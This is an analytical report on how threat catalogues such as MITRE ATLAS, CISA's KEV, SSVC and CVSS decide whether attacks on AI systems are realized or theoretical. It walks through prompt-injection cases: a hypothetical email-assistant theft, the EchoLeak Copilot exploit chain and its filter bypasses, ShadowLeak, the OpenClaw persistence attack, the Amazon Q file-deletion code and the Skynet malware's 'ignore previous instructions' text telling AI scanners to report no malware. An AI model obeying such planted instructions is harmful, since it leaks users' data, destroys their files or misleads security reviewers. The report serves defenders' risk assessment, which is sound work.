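# Evidence standards for recording AI attack techniques as realized or theoretical

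## What does it mean to call an AI attack realized or theoretical?

A threat knowledge base is a public catalogue of methods that attackers use or could use against computer systems, with examples and defences. Security teams use these catalogues to decide what to watch for, what to test and what to repair first. The best known for artificial intelligence (AI) is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS gained a "Technique Maturity" field in September 2025 that grades the evidence behind each method. A method is Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and Realized if a threat actor (a person or group that attacks systems without the owner's permission) has used it in a real incident.

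Such grades affect where money and attention go. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), a post on the blog of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), describes a new filter that lets users prioritise "emerging versus mature threats". A defender who sorts the catalogue by maturity will see the Realized entries first and may never reach the others. The word "theoretical" fits few of those other entries, although people commonly use it for them.

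### One attack, from paper to theft

Suppose a company sells an email assistant that reads a customer's inbox and answers questions about it. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI that reads and writes text. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. So a stranger can email the customer instructions to find the bank details in the inbox and send them to a given web address, written in white on a white background so that the customer doesn't notice them. The assistant reads these instructions and may follow them.

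The general method is a *technique*, and security researchers call this one indirect prompt injection. "Prompt injection" means planting instructions in text that a model reads. It is "indirect" here because the attacker never types anything into the assistant and instead gets the instructions in through the customer's own mail. The attack is theoretical while nobody has tried it and there is only an argument that it should work.

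Now suppose a university group writes its own small assistant, fills an inbox with made-up mail and sends the hidden paragraph. The assistant reveals the bank details in eight out of ten trials, and the group publishes its code and the message. This is a *proof of concept*. It supports the claim that the technique can work against an assistant of this design, but not any claim about the company's product, which may filter incoming mail or refuse to contact unknown web addresses.

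A security firm then buys the product, puts invented bank details into its own account and mails itself the hidden paragraph. The details turn up on a web server that the firm controls. The firm now has a proof of concept against a real product, and it has found a *vulnerability*, which is a specific flaw in a specific product that an attacker could use. The test shows that the company's customers were open to theft that day, but not that any of them lost anything. The finding can also go out of date, because the company can repair the flaw. Even after the repair, the same technique may work on a competitor's assistant.

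Then a criminal sends the paragraph to an accountant, receives a client's bank details and empties the client's account. This is an *incident*. Of all the evidence so far, only the theft supports the claim that someone has used the technique in the wild, that is, against a system they had no permission to attack. One theft doesn't show how often such thefts happen or how many assistants are vulnerable to the message. If the company's filter had stopped the criminal's email, the case would be harder to classify, because catalogues differ on whether a failed attempt counts. The events can also happen in a different order. The criminal may well attack first, and researchers may learn of the technique from the victim.

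### How far the real case went

Each step except the theft has a close public counterpart. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on applications they had built with GPT-4. They also demonstrated it on a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat. When a user opened the chat beside a web page, invisible text on the page could control the chat's answers. They named assistants that read email among the targets.

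Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that reads an employee's mail and files. Two years later, in January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found a way to make it leak them. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*, and it had to get past several defences. Microsoft screened incoming text for planted instructions, so Aim's researchers worded their email as an ordinary request to its human reader. Copilot removed web links from its answers but missed links in a less common notation that puts the address on a separate line. Using that notation for an image made a click unnecessary, because the user's software fetches images automatically, and the address it fetched contained the stolen data. The software would load images only from approved domains, so the researchers passed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the attacker's address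 for them.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which finished fixing it in May 2025. The two companies disclosed it publicly on June 11, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in the wild. In terms of the invented example, EchoLeak reached the stage of the security firm's test, and no known attack followed.

Descriptions of EchoLeak have probably led many readers to believe that attackers used it to steal data. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle presents it as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, and they write of an injection "weaponized" to take data out of a production system. A research team carried out that attack on a real product. SecurityWeek's headline, *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, could be read as news of a theft, though the article describes a flaw that attackers could have used. SC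 Media's headline, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, could be read the same way, though the article reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw.

### Which catalogue records what

ATT&CK is MITRE's older and larger catalogue of attackers' techniques against conventional computer systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that it had 227 techniques for company networks alone in October 2026. MITRE (2020) separates a technique from a "procedure", the specific way an adversary has carried it out, and lists procedures as observed use in the wild. ATLAS follows the same model for AI. According to MITRE (2023), it draws on both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system with permission to test it. Readers of ATLAS therefore have to check which of the two each entry is based on.

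Other lists record individual flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) assigns identifiers to publicly known vulnerabilities, and the CVE Program's *Terminology* ties each identifier to one specific vulnerability. EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. Indirect prompt injection has no identifier of its own because it is a technique that can produce many vulnerabilities. The software developer Simon Willison made a similar point on the day EchoLeak was announced, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products" (Willison, 2025). An identifier also doesn't show that anyone has used a vulnerability in an attack. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, quoted in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's guidance, requires a weakness that does harm when exploited, but doesn't require that anyone has exploited it.

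The US standards institute NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. NIST (2026) announced in April that it could no longer add this information to every record and would prioritize certain groups. The Hacker News (2026) reported that these groups include the flaws in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days.

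Of these, only KEV entries record that an attack has taken place. A CVSS score measures what an attacker could do with a flaw, though people often read a high score as evidence of an attack. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, in the "critical" band, and NVD scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Yet CISA's assessment three days after publication was "Exploitation: none", as shown in the copy of the CVE record at GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database. Success rates in tests also don't show that an attack has taken place outside those tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also covers ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out the contents of a Gmail inbox. The researchers succeeded in 100% of their own repeated controlled tests.

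Here, "incident" means an attack by a threat actor. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-driven archive, uses the word more broadly, counting any alleged harm or near-harm that involves an AI system, according to Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It therefore includes accidents, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, which are irrelevant to grading attacks.

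### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

This report covers attacks on AI systems. The catalogues also include attacks that use AI as a tool against people and ordinary computers. For example, MITRE's ATLAS data of July 2026 lists deepfake-assisted phishing, in which criminals use AI-generated voices or video to pose as someone the victim trusts. In one case it cites, thieves used a fake finance chief to fool an employee of the engineering firm Arup, which reportedly lost $25 million. MITRE's 2023 fact sheet on ATLAS describes an attack in which the target was an AI system. The attackers defeated a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, and losses exceeded $77 million.

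An attack counts as an AI attack if it targets an AI system, whatever tools the attacker uses. If the criminal in the email example has a chatbot write the hidden paragraph, the theft is still an attack on the email assistant. Mixing attacks on AI with attacks that only use AI would distort any count of realized attacks. MITRE's entry on deepfake phishing alone cites ten cases from the AI Incident Database, and none of them is evidence that anyone has turned an AI assistant against its owner. The same distinction now matters for ATT&CK, because its October 2026 release added techniques that MITRE describes as "AI-focused and AI-enabled".

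### Theoretical and unrealized

An attack is *theoretical* if someone has argued that it would work but nobody has shown that it does. It is *unrealized* if there is no record of a threat actor using it, even if it has worked in tests. People often use "theoretical" for both. Greshake and colleagues made a prompt injection attack work on Bing Chat in 2023, yet Reddy and Gujral write that before EchoLeak such attacks were "largely considered theoretical, with no confirmed real-world breaches", as though the lack of breaches made them theoretical. By that reasoning, EchoLeak would be theoretical too, since it has no confirmed breach either.

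MITRE's 2020 account of ATT&CK uses "theoretical" in yet another sense. It contrasts real-world threats with "theoretical techniques that are unlikely to be seen" because they are hard to carry out or of little use to an attacker. That is a forecast of what attackers will do, and it needs its own evidence. The same document handles missing records better, with a category called Unreported for published red-team research where use by adversaries is "unknown". "Unrealized" likewise describes the state of the records. If the accountant in the example waits two years before telling anyone about the theft, the technique stays recorded as unrealized for those two years even though it is in use.

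### Two ways for a grade to be wrong

A catalogue can list an attack as realized when nobody has used it. This mistake first harms defenders, who spend money on filters and staff time to stop the hidden paragraph while delaying work on threats such as stolen passwords. Customers may also leave the company behind the assistant, and a legislature may write rules, because of thefts that never took place. Some of the spending may be early rather than wasted, because adversaries are known to adopt techniques that researchers publish, according to MITRE's 2020 account.

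Readers can make this mistake even when every entry is correct. In the July 2026 data, MITRE grades both LLM prompt injection as a whole and direct injection, where the attacker types into the model, as Realized. It grades indirect injection, which includes the email attack, as only Demonstrated. Someone who reads only the general entry for prompt injection will conclude that criminals have already used the email attack.

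The opposite mistake is to call an attack theoretical when someone has used it. This can harm people who had no part in the decision, such as the accountant's client, who loses money because a security team postponed the repair until next year. An accurate label can also lead to this mistake. "Demonstrated" remains true of a technique that criminals use every week, because tests of it have succeeded, but it misleads a reader who takes the word to mean "not yet used". This mistake is also harder to catch, because anyone who doubts a Realized grade can ask which incident supports it, but nobody can point to a theft that went unnoticed. With ShadowLeak, the data left from the AI provider's own servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might have shown no trace of it.

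The evidence needed to grade a technique as realized depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a threat actor has used the technique. Let *F* be the loss from a false "realized" and *M* the loss from missing a real one. Grading the technique as realized has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, and withholding the grade has an expected loss of *pM*. Grading it as realized therefore has the smaller expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold differs between readers of the same catalogue, though they all see the same label. A hospital whose email assistant can access patient records might put *M* at nine times *F*, and would want the technique graded as realized if *p* were above one in ten. An insurer that sets premiums by counting real attacks may lose as much from a false entry as from a missing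 one, and would want *p* to be above one half.

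## How does MITRE ATLAS grade its techniques?

ATLAS is a matrix. Each column is a tactic, meaning an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or carrying data out of it. The entries in a column are techniques for achieving that goal, and 25 of the techniques have sub-techniques. MITRE publishes ATLAS as a data file with one record per entry. Since version 5.0.0 of the file, released in September 2025, each record has included a one-word maturity grade.

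MITRE's definitions of the three grades differ in more than one respect:

| Grade | Who used the technique | Where | Must it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Researchers | A research or academic setting | Yes |
| Demonstrated | A red team, or someone giving a demonstration | A realistic AI-enabled system | Yes |
| Realized | A threat actor | A real-world incident | The definition requires only use |

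MITRE ATLAS grades a technique as Feasible if it has worked in a laboratory, Demonstrated if a tester has made it work on a realistic system, and Realized if a threat actor has used it. The Realized grade doesn't require the attack to have worked. Read literally, the definitions let a technique become Realized after a criminal's failed attempt, while a researcher's failed attempt earns it no grade. ATLAS also has no grade for an attack that is only theoretical, since even a Feasible technique must have worked somewhere.

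None of the grades measures how certain it is that an attack took place. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for July of that year, counts both of the following cases as incidents, although the first is much better supported than the second. In the first, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and collected at least $3.4 million. He got past the automated identity checks of a company called ID.me by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photograph on a forged driving licence, and a court sent him to prison. In the second, researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one family of ransomware. They inferred that somebody had used a tool to produce many mutated copies of a single file, which then went to a popular virus-sharing site. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and gives no references.

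### What the July 2026 file contains

The catalogue has grown quickly. When MITRE introduced the maturity field, ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. By July 2026 it had 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 68 case studies. A count of the July file gives these grades:

| | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 45 | 51 | 5 | 101 |
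| Sub-techniques | 23 | 41 | 13 | 77 |
| All entries | 68 | 92 | 18 | 178 |

About 38% of all entries are Realized, but many entries describe ordinary preparations for an attack, so this figure should not be reported as the share of AI attacks that criminals have used. For example, buying consumer hardware is a Realized sub-technique, and opening accounts with online services is a Realized technique. Buying a web domain is only Demonstrated, although criminals routinely buy domains. The entry includes a more specific use, in which an attacker buys expired domains that an AI training dataset still links to and puts altered data there. The grade makes sense for that use, but it would puzzle a reader who sees only the entry's name, "Domains".

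### How a case study supports a grade

Each case study in the file has a type, either incident or exercise. The July file has 18 incidents and 50 exercises. A case study breaks an attack into steps and links each step to a technique, so one event can provide evidence for many techniques.

The first exercise listed in the file shows how this works. Researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks wanted to fool a model that detects the messages malware exchanges with its operator. MITRE records six steps, each with its own link:

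1. The team found a paper describing a typical detector on a preprint site (Pre-Print Repositories).
2. They acquired data on about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious messages (Datasets).
3. They trained a stand-in for the target, which caught about 99% of malicious messages (Create Proxy AI Model).
4. They removed parts of the message headers that malware doesn't typically need (Manual Modification).
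5. They queried the model with the altered messages and adjusted them until it failed (Verify Attack).
6. The detector then classed the messages as harmless with more than 80% confidence (Evade AI Model).

Because this was an exercise, it can support a grade of Demonstrated at most. Manual Modification and Evade AI Model are both graded Realized, so those grades must be based on other cases. One candidate is an incident in which phishing sites used company logos altered by hand to get past a commercial detector. The logos fooled the part of the detector that looks for imitated brands, but other parts still flagged the sites.

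The links explain some grades that otherwise look odd. Search Open Technical Databases and its sub-technique Pre-Print Repositories are both Demonstrated, but Journals and Conference Proceedings is only Feasible, even though an attacker can clearly read a journal. The most likely explanation is that researchers in a recorded exercise, such as Palo Alto's, used a preprint site, and that no recorded exercise included using a journal. If so, the grade reflects which cases MITRE has collected and is very little evidence of what attackers read.

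### Broad techniques and their variants

A technique with sub-techniques generally has the same grade as its highest-graded sub-technique. This is true of 22 of the 25 such techniques, and the other three have a higher grade than any of their sub-techniques.

This makes sense, because anyone who has used one kind of prompt injection has used prompt injection. But a technique can be Realized when some of its sub-techniques are not. Fourteen Realized techniques have sub-techniques, 51 in total, and 28 of those are only Demonstrated or Feasible. A reader who assumes that "Realized" applies to everything under the heading will be wrong about more than half of the sub-techniques.

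This can lead a defender to spend money on the wrong threat. Exfiltration via AI Inference API covers attacks that extract secrets by sending a model many queries. ATLAS grades it Realized, along with its sub-technique for copying the model. The other two sub-techniques, working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data and reconstructing the data from the model's answers, are graded only Feasible. A hospital's privacy officer who read only the parent technique's grade might conclude that criminals had already extracted patients' records in this way.

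Craft Adversarial Data, which means altering an input so that a model misreads it, has a similar problem. It is graded Realized, but only one of its five sub-techniques has that grade, the one in which attackers make the changes by hand. The three that use an optimization method to calculate the changes are graded Demonstrated, as is the one that relies on a hidden trigger planted in the model. The overall grade doesn't show that the recorded attackers used the simplest method.

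Acquire Public AI Artifacts covers collecting material that anyone can download, such as models and datasets. It is graded Realized, yet all three of its sub-techniques, Datasets, Models and AI Agent Configuration, are graded Demonstrated. The grades imply that a threat actor has collected public material, but not which kind. MITRE may have linked an incident to the broad technique without choosing a sub-technique, which would be reasonable if the incident report was vague, but the grades don't show whether this happened.

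### Direct prompt injection and the OpenClaw exercise

Direct prompt injection is Realized. PromptRiskDB's *Direct*, a copy of the ATLAS entry on another website, lists ten linked case studies. Eight are exercises.

One of the eight concerns OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people run on their own devices and message through chat apps. In February 2026, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. When OpenClaw read the page, it ran a malicious script without telling its owner. The script added the attacker's instructions to OpenClaw's future system prompts, the instructions a model reads first. From then on, the attacker could keep sending it new commands.

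This was a serious result, but it doesn't support the Realized grade. HiddenLayer's researchers were demonstrating the attack, so the case supports a grade of Demonstrated at most. According to MITRE's summary, the attack also began with indirect injection, because the instructions came from a web page and the attacker never used the assistant. A later step might justify the link to direct injection. Even so, a reader who opens a Realized entry and finds OpenClaw listed first among its examples could easily mistake it for a crime.

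That leaves the two incidents on PromptRiskDB's list. In the first, in July 2025, a GitHub user slipped malicious code into a popular code editor's extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. The code was supposed to start the assistant with orders to delete its users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code in an official release four days later and withdrew that release the following week. Amazon's security team said a syntax error kept the code from running.

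The second is a piece of malware called Skynet, which the security firm Check Point found in June 2025. It contained text telling any AI system that inspected it to ignore previous instructions and report that it had detected no malware. The text didn't work on the models Check Point tried. The malware also looked unfinished, since it displayed the files it collected instead of sending them to anyone.

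Neither incident on the list involves a prompt injection that is known to have worked. Skynet is also an awkward example of direct injection, because its author planted the text in a file for a model to read. That fits ATLAS's definition of *indirect* injection, which is graded only Demonstrated. If MITRE reclassified this one malware sample and continued to count failed attempts, indirect injection would become Realized. The invented email attack on the accountant would then fall under a Realized entry without any new attack having occurred.

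Other evidence may well justify direct injection's grade. In June 2026, after adding all ten of these cases, MITRE added an incident involving a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. The group used stolen customer credentials and custom tools to get past the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and its users produced sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft took the group to court. A label that pointed to this case would be much more informative than "Realized" alone.

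### Failed attacks, researchers and tools for sale

The problem of failed attempts goes beyond prompt injection. MITRE grades Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation as Realized, but only one of the 18 incident summaries, Amazon Q, describes an attempt to make an AI agent destroy data. Poisoning the code of a tool that AI agents use has the same grade, with much stronger evidence. An attacker published a copy of a tool for sending email through the company Postmark, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released an update that secretly copied every outgoing message to the attacker's address. MITRE records that this attack succeeded in stealing users' emails.

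The Amazon Q attack arguably should count anyway. The attacker got destructive code into an official release, and a typing mistake, rather than any defence, prevented the damage. The same grade goes to a company deciding whether to worry about such attacks, which should take this near miss seriously, and to an insurer estimating losses, which needs to know that there were none.

It is also unclear who counts as a threat actor. In 2020, researchers at the security firm spiderSilk got into the private code repository of Clearview AI, which sells a facial recognition tool, through a configuration error. They found working credentials and the keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE classifies this case as an incident and names the researchers as the actor. In January 2026, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels for the AI assistant OpenClaw, then called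 ClawdBot, exposed on the internet. O'Reilly obtained credentials through some of them and in at least one case gained full control of the container running the assistant. MITRE classifies that case as an exercise.

In both cases a security researcher got into other people's live systems and reported what they found. Neither summary indicates that the owners gave permission, and neither intrusion seems to have been meant to cause harm. The two cases should therefore have the same type, whether an incident is defined by lack of permission or by intent to harm. The difference in type matters because only an incident can make a technique Realized.

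A third kind of incident involves no recorded attack. ProKYC is a tool that criminals can buy to defeat identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, using forged documents and deepfake videos. Its sale is good evidence that criminals want to carry out such attacks, but MITRE presents the steps of the case as how a bad actor "could use" the service. A reader has to open the case study to learn that the steps are hypothetical.

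### Grades that look too low

Some grades are too low. The clearest example is deepfake-assisted phishing, a sub-technique that MITRE grades Feasible, the lowest level, defined as having worked in research. Yet MITRE writes in the same entry that adversaries have run extensive campaigns of this kind, and it cites the reported $25 million loss at Arup and an FBI warning about criminals imitating the voices of senior US officials.

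One possible reason is that the definition of Realized requires an incident that targets an AI system, whereas deepfake phishing targets people. But MITRE doesn't apply that condition consistently. It grades Generate Malicious Commands as Realized, and the entry cites LAMEHUG, malware that the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine's security and defence sector. LAMEHUG used a language model to write commands and then ran them on the computers it had infected. As in deepfake phishing, the AI was the attacker's tool rather than the target.

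A simpler explanation is that MITRE bases its grades on case studies, not on the references in an entry's description, and none of the 68 case studies covers deepfake phishing. If so, "Feasible" sometimes means only that ATLAS has no case study yet, not that the attack has worked only in research. A defender who filters out the Feasible entries would miss a fraud that has already cost companies millions.

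Missing case studies don't explain every low grade, however. The Serverless sub-technique, graded Feasible, describes attackers hiding behind a cloud provider's web addresses and gives Google Apps Script as an example. An exercise in the same file used Google Apps Script this way to collect conversations from Google's Bard chatbot. Bard was a live product, so the sub-technique appears to meet the definition of Demonstrated.

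Overlapping entries can also have different grades. Extract LLM System Prompt is graded Feasible, while another entry, for discovering a model's system prompt, is graded Demonstrated, although the two describe nearly the same act. Embedding malware in an AI model file is graded Realized, and in one recorded incident, models on the sharing site Hugging Face gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded them. Yet compromising a machine through an AI file with embedded malware is graded Feasible, so a defender who reads only that entry could think the threat is unproven.

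### Rules for giving and changing a grade

MITRE's September 2025 release notes define the three levels but give no rules for applying them. They don't specify what kind of source is good enough, whether an attempt has to succeed, how recent an incident must be or when to lower a grade.

A rule on dates would matter because some of the incidents are old. In 2016 internet users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to produce abusive messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. A technique graded Realized because of Tay would keep that grade even if no current product learned that way, because the present definition requires that it "has been used", which will always be true. It would lose the grade only if the original report turned out to be wrong. That makes sense for a historical record, but it's a poor guide to what attackers are doing this year.

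A technique's record gives the dates when MITRE created and last changed the entry, but not the date of the grade or the case that justifies it. Most entries have the same modification date, May 27, 2026. A reader who wants to know when and why a technique became Realized has to compare old versions of the file and work through the case studies.

Written rules will probably matter more as the catalogue grows. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS now has monthly releases and new ways for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies. The grade doesn't measure a technique's age, though the maturity filter's contrast between emerging and mature threats could suggest otherwise. The attack that reveals whether someone's record was in a model's training data has been in ATLAS since May 2021 and is still graded Feasible. The sub-technique that covers the Postmark attack was graded Realized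 when it entered the catalogue in July 2026.

### Why ATT&CK uses evidence differently

MITRE uses evidence mainly to decide which techniques to include in ATT&CK, its older catalogue. According to MITRE's 2020 account of ATT&CK's design, the catalogue draws largely on public incident reports so that it stays close to what defenders are likely to face.

MITRE makes two exceptions. It admits techniques from published offensive research, because adversaries may adopt them. It also considers unpublished reports, because organisations keep most incidents to themselves and a catalogue built only from public reports would miss attacks that are already happening.

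ATLAS has far fewer incidents to draw on than ATT&CK. If it admitted only Realized techniques, it would lose 110 of its 178 entries, including indirect prompt injection. Grading the entries is a sensible choice for a young field because it lets MITRE warn defenders about attacks that work before anyone has reported a crime. But it also means that readers must use the grade to separate Realized techniques from the rest, whereas ATT&CK's admission rule filters techniques before they are published.

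ATT&CK's curators also have more categories. They distinguish techniques with publicly reported use from those whose use appears only in non-public reports. Besides the Unreported category, they have another for techniques that attackers are probably using without anyone reporting it. ATLAS has no equivalent categories. If a bank told MITRE in confidence that criminals had hijacked its email assistant, MITRE could grade indirect injection as Realized but would be unable to show readers why. Or it could leave the technique as Demonstrated, and readers would go on believing that nobody had used it.

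## What do other catalogues count as an attack in the wild?

MITRE has published no rule on whether a failed attack, a researcher's break-in or a tool for sale can make a technique Realized. The bodies that track exploited software flaws have had to write such rules because their labels can oblige people to act. A US agency may have three days to fix a flaw after CISA lists it as exploited, and a manufacturer selling in the European Union has 24 hours to report an exploited flaw. The rules these bodies use differ on several points that MITRE leaves open.

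### The KEV catalogue

CISA started its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2021 to tell federal agencies which flaws to repair first. The order behind it, CISA's *BOD 22-01*, gave agencies two weeks to repair most listed flaws and six months for those with identifiers from before 2021. CISA reasoned that attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, so an agency that worked through every flaw with a high severity score would spend most of its time on flaws that nobody was using.

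CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists a vulnerability only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy, usually a vendor update. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts exploitation as active only when there is reliable evidence that "execution of malicious code was performed by an actor" without the system owner's permission.

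CISA counts failed attempts. Its examples are an attack on a system that turns out not to be vulnerable and an attack on a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract and record intruders. CISA treats even a successful attack on a honeypot as only an attempt, because the attacker gets no real information. The wording is muddled, since the definition requires code to execute but the account of attempts covers code that doesn't. But the examples make clear that the attacker must have been trying to succeed against a live target. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept don't count, even when a proof of concept is published.

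CISA is much stricter about its sources. It accepts a vendor's own advisory as accurate, but traces press reports and academic papers back to the original evidence. If it doesn't consider the information "100% accurate", it leaves the flaw out and keeps an internal note in case better evidence turns up. The public can't always verify its listings. SecurityWeek's *CISA Clarifies Criteria for Adding Vulnerabilities to ‘Must Patch’ List* notes that some listed flaws had no apparent public reports of malicious use, although CISA had confirmed that attackers had exploited every one.

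A KEV entry, like a Realized grade in ATLAS, records past attacks. CISA warns that adding a flaw doesn't mean that attacks are happening now. The agency removes an entry only if the vendor's update causes more trouble than the flaw, and restores it once the vendor has fixed the update.

The entry conditions would exclude many attacks on AI systems, however well documented. Indirect prompt injection doesn't qualify because it has no CVE identifier. A break-in that relied only on a stolen password doesn't qualify either, because it exploited no flaw in a product. A flaw in an assistant that runs entirely on the provider's servers may have an identifier but leave customers with nothing to install.

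The phrase "malicious code" is another obstacle. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) point out in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* that it excludes denial-of-service attacks, which can disable a system without running any code on it. The hidden paragraph in the invented email attack is ordinary English. CISA could reasonably treat it as code because the assistant follows its instructions, but the published criteria don't settle whether it counts.

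### What a KEV entry sets in motion

In June 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 order with *BOD 26-04* (2026), which bases the deadline for a repair on four things: whether the affected system is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CISA publishes the last three for every CVE identifier, and each agency determines the first for itself.

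The most dangerous combinations have a three-day deadline, according to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026). Agencies must also check those systems for signs that an intruder is already inside, because an update rarely removes one. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. Agencies have until about December 7, 2026 to meet the new deadlines in every case.

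CISA acts on exploited flaws before it knows how much damage attackers have done. In late October it gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with such flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. Acting early is sensible for an order to install updates, because an update may come too late to help if agencies wait for investigators to count the victims.

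### SSVC and the evidence people can see

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for ranking vulnerabilities. One of its branches asks about the present state of exploitation, and CERT/CC's *Exploitation*, from the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that maintains SSVC, gives three possible answers:

- **None:** there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept.
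- **Public PoC:** a proof of concept is available in the usual public collections, or the flaw has a well-known method of exploitation.
- **Active:** there is "shared, observable, reliable evidence" that real attackers are using the exploit in the wild, with credible public reporting.

The answer can change what an organisation does. If attackers can exploit a flaw automatically to gain total control of a system of medium importance, None leads to "Track" in the tree in CISA (2022), meaning the ordinary update schedule is enough. Public PoC leads to "Track*", which keeps that schedule but calls for closer watching. Active leads to "Act", which means telling the organisation's leaders and repairing the flaw as soon as possible.

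Failed attacks count here too. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About Exploitation* advises analysts to choose Active if their own monitoring detects attempts. It also notes that public reporting may be incomplete and that an analyst who chooses None may have missed an attack. Since the answer can change quickly, it suggests repeating the search as often as once a day. CISA's guide says answers should be dated.

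The scale's emphasis on shared evidence leaves no clear value for attacks known only from private reports. Suppose a bank tells CERT/CC in confidence that criminals have hijacked its email assistant, and no proof of concept is public. The report is too private for Active, and None doesn't fit because there is evidence. An earlier version of the scale put private evidence and widespread hearsay under the proof-of-concept value, but the current version has dropped both. CISA's guide has no "unknown" option and tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events.

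"Well-known method of exploitation" is also open to interpretation. CERT/CC lists types of flaw that an analyst could mark as having a proof of concept without searching for one, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Prompt injection isn't on the list, though it seems to qualify, since anyone who can write an email can try it.

### CVSS and the tools attackers might use

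Version 4 of CVSS, the severity scoring system, has an optional field called exploit maturity. According to CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, the field's top value, Attacked, applies when someone has reported attempted or successful attacks, or when someone has made a tool that simplifies attacks, such as an exploit toolkit, even if it is available only privately. The middle value, Proof-of-Concept, applies when exploit code is public but the analyst knows of no attacks or such tools. The lowest, Unreported, applies when the analyst knows of no public exploit code, attacks or such tools.

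CVSS can therefore rate a flaw as Attacked even if nobody has attacked it. This makes more sense because the field measures how *likely* an attack is, and a ready-made toolkit makes one more likely. SSVC's exploitation branch explicitly doesn't predict anything, so the same toolkit can earn a flaw the top value in CVSS but only Public PoC in SSVC. Someone who translated one label into the other could report a likely attack as one that had happened.

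Blank fields cause a similar problem. FIRST (2023), the association of incident response teams that owns CVSS, specifies that the formula uses the highest severity when an analyst leaves the field unset. This is a cautious way to score severity, but the score can then reflect the worst case for exploitation only because nobody has looked, which provides no evidence about attackers.

CVSS improved one label by replacing "Unproven", the lowest value in earlier versions, with "Unreported". The old label covered flaws with no exploit code and those whose exploit was "theoretical". The new one describes what the analyst knows and allows for an attack that nobody has disclosed.

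### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that connect to a device or network. It defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in ..." without the owner's permission. This wording resembles CISA's definition, but an explanatory recital describes a narrower case, in which a manufacturer establishes that a malicious actor used a flaw in its product to cause a security breach affecting its users or other people. The recital also exempts flaws found through good-faith testing.

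The definition determines when a legal duty applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in products on the EU market, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first notice is due within 24 hours and an update within 72 hours, according to Ruohonen and Timmers. The European Union (2024) also requires a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

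A failed attack seems to fall outside this duty, since "has exploited" suggests success and the recital refers to a breach. Manufacturers can report near misses voluntarily. Attacks on honeypots are less clear, because an attacker who takes over a decoy has exploited the flaw in somebody's system but hasn't harmed any user. The recital suggests that these attacks don't count, though a regulator could read the definition more broadly.

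Ruohonen and Timmers raise the more basic question of whose evidence counts as "reliable evidence". If manufacturers alone decide, they may report too little. But a manufacturer that doesn't report takes a risk, because public authorities do their own monitoring and may later show that it should have reported.

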